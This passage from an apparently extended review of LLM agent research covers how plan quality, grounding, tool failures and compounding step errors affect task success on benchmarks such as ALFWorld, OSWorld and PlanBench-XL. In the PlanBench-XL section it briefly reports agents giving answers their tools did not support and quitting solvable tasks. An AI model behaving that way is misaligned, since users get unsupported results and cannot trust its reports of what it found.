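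They then calculated the correlation (*r*) between a plan's score and whether the agent completed the task. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship with success. There were twenty correlations, because each model worked in five ways (with a plan as text and with each of the four executors) and the researchers reported two runs of each. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.18, with an average of 0.03, and eleven were negative.

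With 134 tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.17 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the largest of the twenty correlations, 0.181, does. Chance would be expected to produce one such result in twenty even if there were no relationship.

The average scores for each planning style support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. DeepSeek's search plans scored 2.53 and led to success 91% of the time, while its sequential plans scored 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time. The two styles used different executors, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of plan quality. The results do show how much the executor matters, since DeepSeek's plans also averaged 2.84 in the plan-as-text condition, where only 48% of attempts succeeded.

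### Why a real relationship could look this weak

Two statistical effects could hide a real relationship in these data. One is range restriction, which occurs when the things being compared are too alike. Height helps in basketball, but it would predict success poorly among players who are all about two metres tall.

The plans in this study were similar in that way, at least to the judge. When DeepSeek's plans average 2.84 out of 3, at most 16% of them can have scored below the maximum, or about 21 of 134. The correlation then depends on how those few plans happened to turn out. If the correlation in a more varied pool of plans is *r*, and the scores in the study vary only *u* times as much (measured by their standard deviation), the standard formula for what the study would find is

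*r*(restricted) = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With a correlation of 0.30 in the wider pool and half the usual variation, that gives 0.15 / √0.9325, or about 0.16.

The results for search fit this explanation. Search plans had the lowest average scores for both models, which left more room for the scores to vary, and all four correlations for search were positive, averaging 0.13. But four correlations are too few to support a strong conclusion, and a search plan is a set of alternatives rather than a single plan.

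The other effect is attenuation, in which random errors in either measurement pull the correlation towards zero. Its size depends on reliability, the correlation one would expect between two measurements of the same thing:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(reliability of plan scores × reliability of outcomes)

Repeated attempts at the same task give an estimate of how reliable the outcomes are. With DeepSeek and the search executor, 8.2% of single attempts failed, and two attempts at the same task both failed 3.7% of the time. Both would fail 8.2% of the time if failure depended only on the task, and 0.7% of the time if it were pure chance. The observed 3.7% is about 40% of the way from 0.7% to 8.2%, which makes the reliability about 0.4. This estimate is rough because the agent also wrote new plans for each attempt.

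The reliability of the plan scores is harder to assess. Gemma-4-26B, which scored the plans, is a small model that completed only 15% of ALFWorld tasks itself when given a plan as text. Its scoring rubric follows *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents. In one test of that framework, the judges agreed with people 82% of the time on a three-point scale, but they were scoring qualities other than the plan. High agreement can also be weak evidence of reliability when nearly every plan deserves the same score.

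Suppose the plan scores have a reliability of 0.5. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as 0.13 (0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.4)), which is too small to detect with 134 tasks. If range restriction had first reduced the true correlation to 0.16, it would appear as 0.07, not far from the study's average of 0.03.

The study could therefore have missed a modest relationship, but a strong one is much harder to reconcile with the results. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.80 in the wider pool would appear as about 0.25, and none of the twenty observed correlations was that high. Differences in task difficulty should also have raised the correlations. So the study gives little reason to trust a plan that scored 3 more than one that scored 2, but it does not show that plan quality is irrelevant. Studies of research ideas, covered in a later section, have also found that ratings predict results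 only weakly.

It is also hard for such a judge to do well in ALFWorld. Neither the planner nor the judge is told in advance whether the mug is on the countertop or in a cupboard, so two equally sensible plans can differ only in which one guesses correctly.

### Improving the plan and keeping the executor the same

The best way to test whether plan quality causes success is to change only the plan. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, with an agent that uses software tools to carry out requests in ordinary English.

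In one of their examples, a user wants Monday's forecast for both Paris and Nice, plus Tuesday's for Nice alone. A language model first turns the request into three goals, one for each forecast. A program has already translated the tool catalogue into PDDL, the planning notation described earlier. The forecast tool, for example, needs coordinates and a date, which other tools can supply. A classical planner then searches for the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goals. It returns five steps: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. During execution, a language model fills in the details and adds a second city lookup and a second date lookup. The program checks each call before it runs.

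In the key experiment, the researchers replaced the classical planner with a language model and changed nothing else. The language model got the same goals and tool descriptions, and one chance to repair a plan that failed validation. The table shows how many percentage points higher the agent scored with the classical planner on four tool-use benchmarks.

| Language model | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail | Turns ended by an invalid LLM plan |
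|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4% |

Every difference is statistically significant for the first two models, but for GPT-5 mini only the difference on ToolSandbox is significant. GPT-5 mini wrote few invalid plans, so a better planner had less to fix.

Invalid plans explain part of the classical planner's advantage, because the agent had to give up on the user's request if the repair failed. But the classical planner also led by 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.4) on tasks where the language model had never written an invalid plan. Both planners' plans for those tasks were sound, at least in the simplified world of the tool descriptions. The language model's valid plans sometimes contained extra steps or changed settings in an awkward order, which gives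 an executor more chances to make mistakes.

Shrestha and colleagues call the 9.8 points descriptive because these tasks were not a random sample. The selection probably favours the language model, because it keeps the tasks on which the model planned well. The result is therefore good evidence that one valid plan can be worse than another.

The researchers also tested a simpler planner that ignores whether one action can undo another, for example by changing a setting that switches off something a later step needs. On ToolSandbox tasks that depend on the state of a phone, such as sending a message, which requires mobile service to be on, this planner scored 8.9 points lower than the full planner. On the three benchmarks whose tool descriptions contained no such effects, the two planners did about equally well.

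Sun and colleagues more directly tested the effect of improving a plan. In addition to the planning benchmark described earlier, they had three models write plans for 200 ToolSandbox tasks and 200 τ²-bench tasks (simulated customer-service conversations). Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan, and the model that had written the plan revised it once. The same executor then ran both versions. ToolSandbox scores, which go up to 100, measure how closely the agent's run matches the expected one. τ²-bench gives a reward between 0 and 1.

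| Benchmark and model | Correct plans, before → after | Result, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

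All six results improved, but by much less than the plans did. In the last row, the clearest case, the share of correct plans almost doubled while the reward rose by 0.07. Before the revision, the agent earned more reward than its plans would suggest, presumably because it improvised around their faults. Afterwards, it missed some of the reward even though most of its plans were correct. One weakness of the experiment is that the critic used supervision that the planner could not see. The critic was instructed not to reveal the answers, but useful criticism can still reveal something about them.

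Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *PEAR* that replacing the planner with a weaker model lowered success on ordinary office, banking and travel tasks more than replacing the executor with one did.

A plan that looks better to a reader can make an agent less likely to succeed. Liu and colleagues gave their bug-fixing agents altered versions of the standard plan, and a poor plan lowered success more than having no plan did. Adding phases that most programmers would approve of, such as running the existing tests before starting, could also lower success if they clashed with the way the model normally worked. Repeating the standard plan every five steps made the agents follow it more closely and succeed more often.

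Even a plan the agent follows may not help it succeed. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested plans that prioritized which information an agent should look up first. In one group of retail tasks, the plans shifted the agent's first choice by 93 percentage points, but it succeeded 80.0% of the time with no plan and 77.8% and 75.6% of the time with the two plans. Across nine groups of tasks and models, adding a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points.

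### Whether models that plan better are better agents

Models that write better plans can succeed more often even if, within each model, better plans are no more likely to succeed than worse ones. Suppose one model's plans average 2.0 out of 3 and succeed 30% of the time, while another's average 2.8 and succeed 70% of the time. Each model might still do equally well with its best and worst plans. The difference between the models could arise because a more capable model tends to be better at both writing plans and carrying them out. Ranking models by planning score can therefore help someone choose a model without helping them decide which of its plans to approve.

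There is little direct evidence on this question, but most of it suggests a link between better plans and more success. Of the three models in Sun and colleagues' revision experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most correct complete plans on the researchers' planning benchmark (36.5%), followed by Qwen3-VL-235B and then GPT-4o. The models ranked in the same order by reward on τ²-bench when they used their unrevised plans. On ToolSandbox, Gemini was again ahead and the other two were practically tied.

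In Shrestha and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini wrote the fewest invalid plans, followed by Qwen3-32B and then gpt-oss-20b. When the models worked as ordinary agents, without the planning system, their success rates followed the same order on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was τ²-bench retail, where gpt-oss-20b completed 47.4% of tasks and Qwen3-32B completed 33.3%. Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation in either study.

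Larger comparisons tend to use general tests, which don't isolate planning, instead of planning scores. *PACE* (2026) argues for predicting agent performance from cheaper tests, since tasks such as fixing software bugs require planning, writing code and checking it, all of which ordinary benchmarks already measure. *APTBench* (2025), however, found that models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding correlated only weakly, and mostly negatively, with their scores on agent benchmarks. Strong models all score near the top of several of these older tests, and this narrow range may partly explain the result.

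Experiments that combine different models suggest that planning and execution are at least partly separate skills. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested every pairing of three models on web tasks, with one model planning and the other carrying out the plan. Mixed pairs generally did better than a model working from its own plans, and GPT-4.1 mini seemed better suited to planning and Gemini 2.5 Flash to acting. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B carried out the same stored plans, and Claude succeeded more often whichever of the two planners had written them.

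## Turning correct plan steps into actions, and recovering when they fail

Aghzal and colleagues describe a web agent that had to filter a list for the "Safety department" as one step of a task. It clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. They class this as an execution failure because the step itself was reasonable. Specifically, the agent failed at grounding, which means turning an abstract step into a concrete action that exists in the environment, in this case a click on the right element of the page.

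Grounding is only the start of carrying out a step, and the agent can go wrong at each later point too.

| Point in the step | What the agent has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Find the element that the step refers to | It picks a similar element or invents one |
| Acting | Click, type or select in a way the software accepts | The click lands in the wrong place |
| Checking | Compare the new page with the intended result | It moves on although the step has failed |
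| Recovering | Retry, find another route or rewrite the plan | It repeats the same action or gives up |

An agent can fail either in choosing an action or in carrying it out. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which trains a second model to catch mistakes, distinguishes an agent that has the right intention but the wrong screen coordinates from one that scrolls around looking for something already in view. A correct choice can also fail because of timing. In a travel-booking task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, a promotional pop-up drifts across the screen. The agent correctly locates the close button in a screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives.

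An agent that checks its work can recover from any of these mistakes. If the agent looking for the Safety department had noticed it was reading about safety practices, it could have gone back a page.

### Live websites with the plan supplied

Aghzal and colleagues gave human-written plans to three small models. The most successful, GPT-5 nano, completed 36.4% of the tasks and finished every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans. Because the two rates are so close, most of the failures probably occurred while the agent was working through the subgoals. If many of the plans had been unsound, the agent would more often have finished every subgoal without reaching the goal.

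The next table shows how often each model made four kinds of mistake. Each row uses a different denominator, so the percentages in a column can't be meaningfully added.

| Mistake | As a share of | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that changed nothing on the page | All actions | 34.2% | About 25% | 41.2% |
| Link that led nowhere | Direct jumps to a web address | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
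| Action outside the intended website | All actions | 16.7% | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| Same action more than three times | Failures | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the actions in the first row may have been harmless, since the agents could save information for later without changing the page. No single row is enough to explain which model did best. Claude Haiku 4.5 wasted the fewest actions and followed the fewest dead links, but it succeeded less often than GPT-5 nano.

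The way an agent has to express its actions matters a great deal. Aghzal and colleagues compared three formats:

- The model writes out the full action, including the element it wants to use. With this format, 34.0% of actions were invalid, mostly because the model named something that wasn't on the page.
- The model picks a numbered action from a list of everything possible on the current page. Only 2.0% of actions were invalid.
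- The model has a wider set of tools, including a web search and direct jumps to an address. Here 3.0% of actions were invalid.

Changing the action format can prevent a model from choosing buttons that don't exist, but the uncertainty that led to those errors remains, so an agent with few invalid actions can still choose badly. When uncertain, models given the numbered list tended to pick an arbitrary item, while those given the wider set of tools tended to search the web or guess an address, which could take them off the site. One agent got its information from Wikipedia instead of ESPN, the sports site it was supposed to use.

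These results come from small models that read each page as text, without screenshots, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents can do. GPT-5 nano was also the judge for all three models. The researchers agreed with 82% of the 50 subgoal verdicts they checked and 86% of the 50 whole-task verdicts. A wrong subgoal verdict affects the run as well as the score, because the agent uses it to decide whether to move on.

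### Why a revised plan can match worse and work better

When an agent couldn't complete a subgoal, Aghzal and colleagues let it revise its plan once. They compared the original and revised plans with the human ones, using a language model to match the steps. By this measure, revision made the plans worse. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary English and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL.

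The agents nevertheless completed more subgoals and more tasks with the revised plans, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. The revised plans probably worked better because they drew on more information. A model writes its first plan from the homepage, but revises it after seeing some of the site's other pages and what went wrong. In the earlier Great Escape example, where the drop-down menu failed to select the park, a useful revision would avoid the menu, making the plan less like the human one but more likely to work.

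The instructions also caused part of the fall in likeness. If the agent decided its original plan was still usable, it had to list only the remaining steps. A revised plan could therefore score lower for leaving out steps the agent had already completed. This probably helps explain why the share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

The improvement in success is also hard to attribute to the new plans alone, because replanning gives the agent more time on the task. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same number of extra actions with its old plan. But even if the extra time accounted for the whole improvement, similarity to the reference plan still fell while success rose. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a plan will be useful, at least once the agent has learned something the reference's author didn't take into account.

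### Tools that fail partway through

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery more directly, with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 software tools. Despite the name, it has little in common with PlanBench's block-stacking problems. To find a refund's status, for example, an agent might first need an order number, and need another piece of information to get that. Every task requires at least five different tool calls. The agent can't see all the tools, so it has to search for them by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both.

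Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the tasks correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%. Liu and colleagues then disabled some of the tools that agents needed, always leaving at least one way to reach the answer. They replaced each disabled tool with one of three substitutes:

- A tool that returns an error message.
- A tool that appears to work but returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna".
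- A tool that does something similar but different, such as looking up the status of the order instead of the refund.

When only one working route was left, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30%. When that route was also the longest one, accuracy fell to 11.4%. Some of that further drop reflects the route's length, since tasks with longer solutions were harder even when every tool worked.

Silent failures did the most damage. Agents never passed an error message to a later tool as if it were data, but after a silent failure they passed on the wrong value 42% of the time (56% for GPT-5.4). Every later call could then look normal while taking the agent further from the answer. The third kind of substitute caused little trouble, because its name and description usually revealed to the models that it did the wrong job.

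Agents often failed to recover even when nothing had been disabled. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made a call that contributed nothing, and never made progress again. Across the four models in this analysis, agents had already found a tool that would have helped before 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs. They tended to use tools from their latest searches and neglect those found earlier.

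The models then ended their failed runs in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77% of them, saying that it couldn't determine the answer, although it had been told that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching without making progress, while Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B usually gave an answer that its tools didn't support. Telling agents to keep exploring didn't help much. In one experiment with disabled tools, the researchers did this whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, but most models improved by less than five percentage points.

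PlanBench-XL covers only one kind of business, and its tools are artificial. The agents didn't have to write a complete plan first, so the results show how well they change course more than how well they repair a written plan. The analysis of failed runs leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, which may recover better than the others.

### The knowing-doing gap

An agent may also work out the right action and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a game in which a model has 50 presses of coloured buttons to get as much reward as possible. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average, so the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

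There is a standard rule for this problem, called the upper confidence bound. It gives each button a score made up of its average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player presses the button more often. In a simple version,

score = average reward + √(1 / number of presses)

The rule also requires the player to try every button before relying on the scores. Suppose the first presses of green, red and blue gave rewards of 1.41, 0.45 and −1.91, and yellow and orange are untried. Green has the highest score, 1.41 + 1 = 2.41, but the rule picks yellow or orange next, whereas a greedy player would press green again.

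Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. When the reasoning was correct, however, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

The researchers then trained smaller versions of the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. In games with ten buttons, the smallest version tried about 12 percentage points more of them after training. Both trained versions also earned rewards closer to those of the best possible play. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons increased exploration further.

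Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27B model but trained the 2B and 9B models. Their main results for the trained models cover exploration and lost reward, which don't show how often a model acted on its own correct reasoning.

The gap may also be narrower in scope than its name suggests. When the researchers had the 27B model try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the standard rule. Its main weakness was failing to try new options, rather than a general inability to carry out what it had decided. The model is also old and fairly small, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents.

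A related failure appears in longer tasks. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls it "state drift" when an up-to-date fact is in the model's input but the agent acts on an old or incomplete version. For example, an agent might read that a meeting has moved to Thursday and still book a room for Wednesday. This differs from the button game, where the model had stated the right answer just before it acted. Better retrieval doesn't fix state drift, because the agent already has the current fact.

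### Is grounding still the main loss?

Most of the stronger agents that researchers have studied in 2026 fail more often because they don't check results, keep track of the task or gather enough information than because they can't turn a correct plan step into an action. Four studies that sorted failed runs by cause allow a rough comparison.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had done what was asked or because the task was impossible. For the 122 genuine failures, they looked for the earliest mistake that doomed the run. The most common, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

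*ElderBench* (2026) examines 63 failed runs by AutoGLM, an agent that operates a phone, on tasks designed around older adults. *RoboQuest* (2026) tests much stronger models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) on physical tasks that require them to search, inspect and test things. *EgoUseBench* (2026) has agents find items on websites from a user's description or an image.

| Study | Failures in grounding or physical action | Other main causes |
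|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 13.9% | Checking and feedback, 39.3%; planning, 35.2% |
| *ElderBench* | 3.2% | Misunderstood requests and capability limits, 57.1%; planning and keeping track, 33.3% |
| *RoboQuest* | 19–23% | Missing evidence, 38–41%; wrong decisions, 25–34% |
| *EgoUseBench*, basic setting | 90.2% | Not comparable |

EgoUseBench is the clear exception, partly because much of the agent's task is matching a description to the right item, so that is where it is most likely to fail. In another setting, where the request could change partway through, two of the four models failed most often because they settled on a target too early or kept pursuing an old one.

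The exact percentages are only a rough guide because each study defined its categories differently. In Dong and colleagues' audit, the two language models that labelled the runs agreed only moderately about causes (a kappa of 0.41), and people had to settle the disagreements. More than half of the runs came from a collection published in 2025, so they don't all represent recent agents. Still, grounding could be the main cause of failure in the first three studies only if they had badly undercounted it.

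Noticing that a click did nothing is part of carrying out a plan. If Dong and colleagues' checking failures count as execution, execution still accounts for more of the genuine failures than planning does (53% versus 35%). But the kind of execution error that matters most has changed.

OSWorld 2.0 gives the same impression for desktop work. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark but only 20.6% of the new ones, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agents could generally click, type and write code well enough, but they failed because they forgot requirements, worked from outdated information or submitted results without checking them. In a purchasing task, for instance, a chat message changed the rules partway through, and the agent kept following the old ones. In an analysis of five models' behaviour, recovering from mistakes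 or repairing them made up less than 7% of each model's activity.

Experiments that change the software around a model provide stronger evidence than studies that sort failures afterwards. *StateAct* (2026) lets an agent read and change a program's data through code. For example, the agent can request the contents of a spreadsheet cell directly. This approach avoids most errors in reading the screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised the completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 from 8.3% to 11.1%, or from about 9 of the 108 tasks to 12.

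Helping the agent keep track of its work can make a larger difference, though this evidence comes from the short tasks. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes software that keeps important facts available to the model, warns it about unsaved work and repeated failures, and inspects the computer before the first action. With this software and no additional training, the agent completed 93.5% of tasks in the earlier version of OSWorld, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model.

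*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, found that adding more software around a model did not consistently make agents more reliable. It also found that agents that did well on individual parts of a task often failed to complete the whole task.

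## How small errors add up over long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. A small, steady error rate could therefore account for many failures on long tasks, even when every plan is sound. Researchers have tested this idea by fitting curves to agents' results on tasks of different lengths, and by giving models tasks that are long but otherwise easy.

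### The horizon formula

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that an agent carries out a single step correctly. Assume that p never changes, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes H steps with probability p × p × … × p, or p^H. To find the length at which its success rate has fallen to s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

p^H = s

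H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent's 50% horizon is the number of steps it can take before its chance of completing the task falls to 50%. When its per-step accuracy p is close to 1, this horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it. Sinha and colleagues argue that single-step scores therefore make progress look slower than it is. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to such a score, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Tasks that need high reliability must still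 be short, since an agent with 99.9% step accuracy can take only 10 steps before its success rate drops below 99%.

### What recovery adds

Real agents can sometimes repair a mistake. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, a step ends well when it is right the first time or when it is wrong and then repaired:

effective accuracy = p + (1 − p)r

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and repairs a fraction r = 0.9 of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999. This lengthens its 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors to begin with.

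The formula is optimistic because it assumes that repairs take no extra work and that all errors are equally easy to catch. In the experiments with disabled tools described earlier, agents handled error messages well but often passed on wrong values that triggered no error message. Suppose half of an agent's errors are visible and half are silent, and that it repairs 90% of the visible ones and none of the others. Then r is 0.45 and the horizon is 126 steps. Repairing every visible error would raise it to only 138.

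Some agents also have trouble recovering from early errors. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of agents in fully predictable environments, found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong turn. Agents that looked ahead at where each choice would lead recovered consistently, wherever the first error occurred.

### Do agents have a half-life?

If the error rate is constant, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, because p cancels out:

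H(80%) / H(50%) = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured task length in minutes of human work, which made it possible to test the constant-error model without knowing what counts as a step. The data came from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task AI agents can complete, and that had timed people on 170 software and reasoning tasks. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour one.

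Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, whereas Ord's curve predicts about a third, but Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

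Claude's result was not a fluke, however. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-error hypothesis after a new analysis of METR's data fitted a more flexible curve:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

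Here λ sets the overall length scale and k sets how the error rate changes during the task. The error rate stays constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37. On this curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/k), so METR's ratios of a quarter to a sixth correspond to a k between about 0.8 and 0.6.

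When success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, the cause may be a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than agents becoming less likely to fail once they have got through the start of a task. Suppose that agents have a constant 1% chance of failing at each step in half of all tasks, and a constant 10% chance in the other half. The success rate drops by 5.5% over the first step, but by only 2.2% between tasks of 20 steps and tasks of 21, because most of the remaining successes come from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this kind cannot rule out an error rate that rises within each task.

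Repeated runs of the same task help show whether some tasks are harder for an agent than others. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of some length. Two runs of one task will both succeed 25% of the time if the tasks are equally hard, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Zhao used this agreement between runs to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that error rates fall over the course of a task. For several of the strongest models, the results suggested that error rates rise.

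That conclusion depends on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen these added only 144 tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

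So a model's step accuracy is not fixed, even when the steps are identical. Assuming a constant error rate is still a reasonable first approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three simple curves on 10,664 agent runs, and the constant-error curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

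Extrapolating to high reliability is much riskier. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that no theory can yet predict how their performance declines.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Curves fitted to whole tasks reveal little about why individual steps fail. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, described earlier, the prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Their dictionary paired 100 five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In the basic version, each turn named one word, and the model had to reply with the new total without writing out any reasoning.

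In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

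The first turn is a little easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, but accuracy kept falling on later turns. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

The main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of the total. When the researchers tested the parts of the task separately, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and adding two numbers, but they slowly got worse at adding each new number to a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly found that inserting blocks of text into a long task harmed the model's ability to keep a counter far more than its ability to handle the current step.

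Larger models kept performing well for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones did just as well on the first turn. The task requires no outside knowledge, so the larger models' advantage must come from something other than knowledge, such as more reliable processing. Letting a smaller model answer several times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly. If its mistakes had been independent, voting should have removed most of them.

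### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall over a long task because the input keeps growing, or because earlier mistakes in the input lead the model to make more like them. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any decline with an error-free history had to come from length, and because every version was the same length, any further decline had to come from the errors.

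Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

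Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's horizon was so short. The horizon depends only on when the first mistake happens, and until then the history contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning matters more for agents that have a chance to recover, because an error they don't repair lowers their accuracy on later steps.

Thinking made a large difference. Thinking models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removes the model's earlier reasoning from its input after each turn.

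Other remedies were less successful:

- Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning.
- Asking models to recheck their previous total helped some of them at first, but it used up the space available for input sooner. The thinking models sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.
- Showing models only their most recent turns worked well, but an agent can do this only if it no longer needs the earlier ones.

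Later studies suggest that the problem is not universal but remains partly unsolved. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that including failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20%. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models in 36-turn dialogues that contained either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. Averaged over all prompts, correcting the history made no significant difference on one standard measure of similarity to the expected reply and a small but consistent difference on another. But with one overloaded prompt, the models that saw their own replies diverged from the correct replies within ten turns and never recovered.

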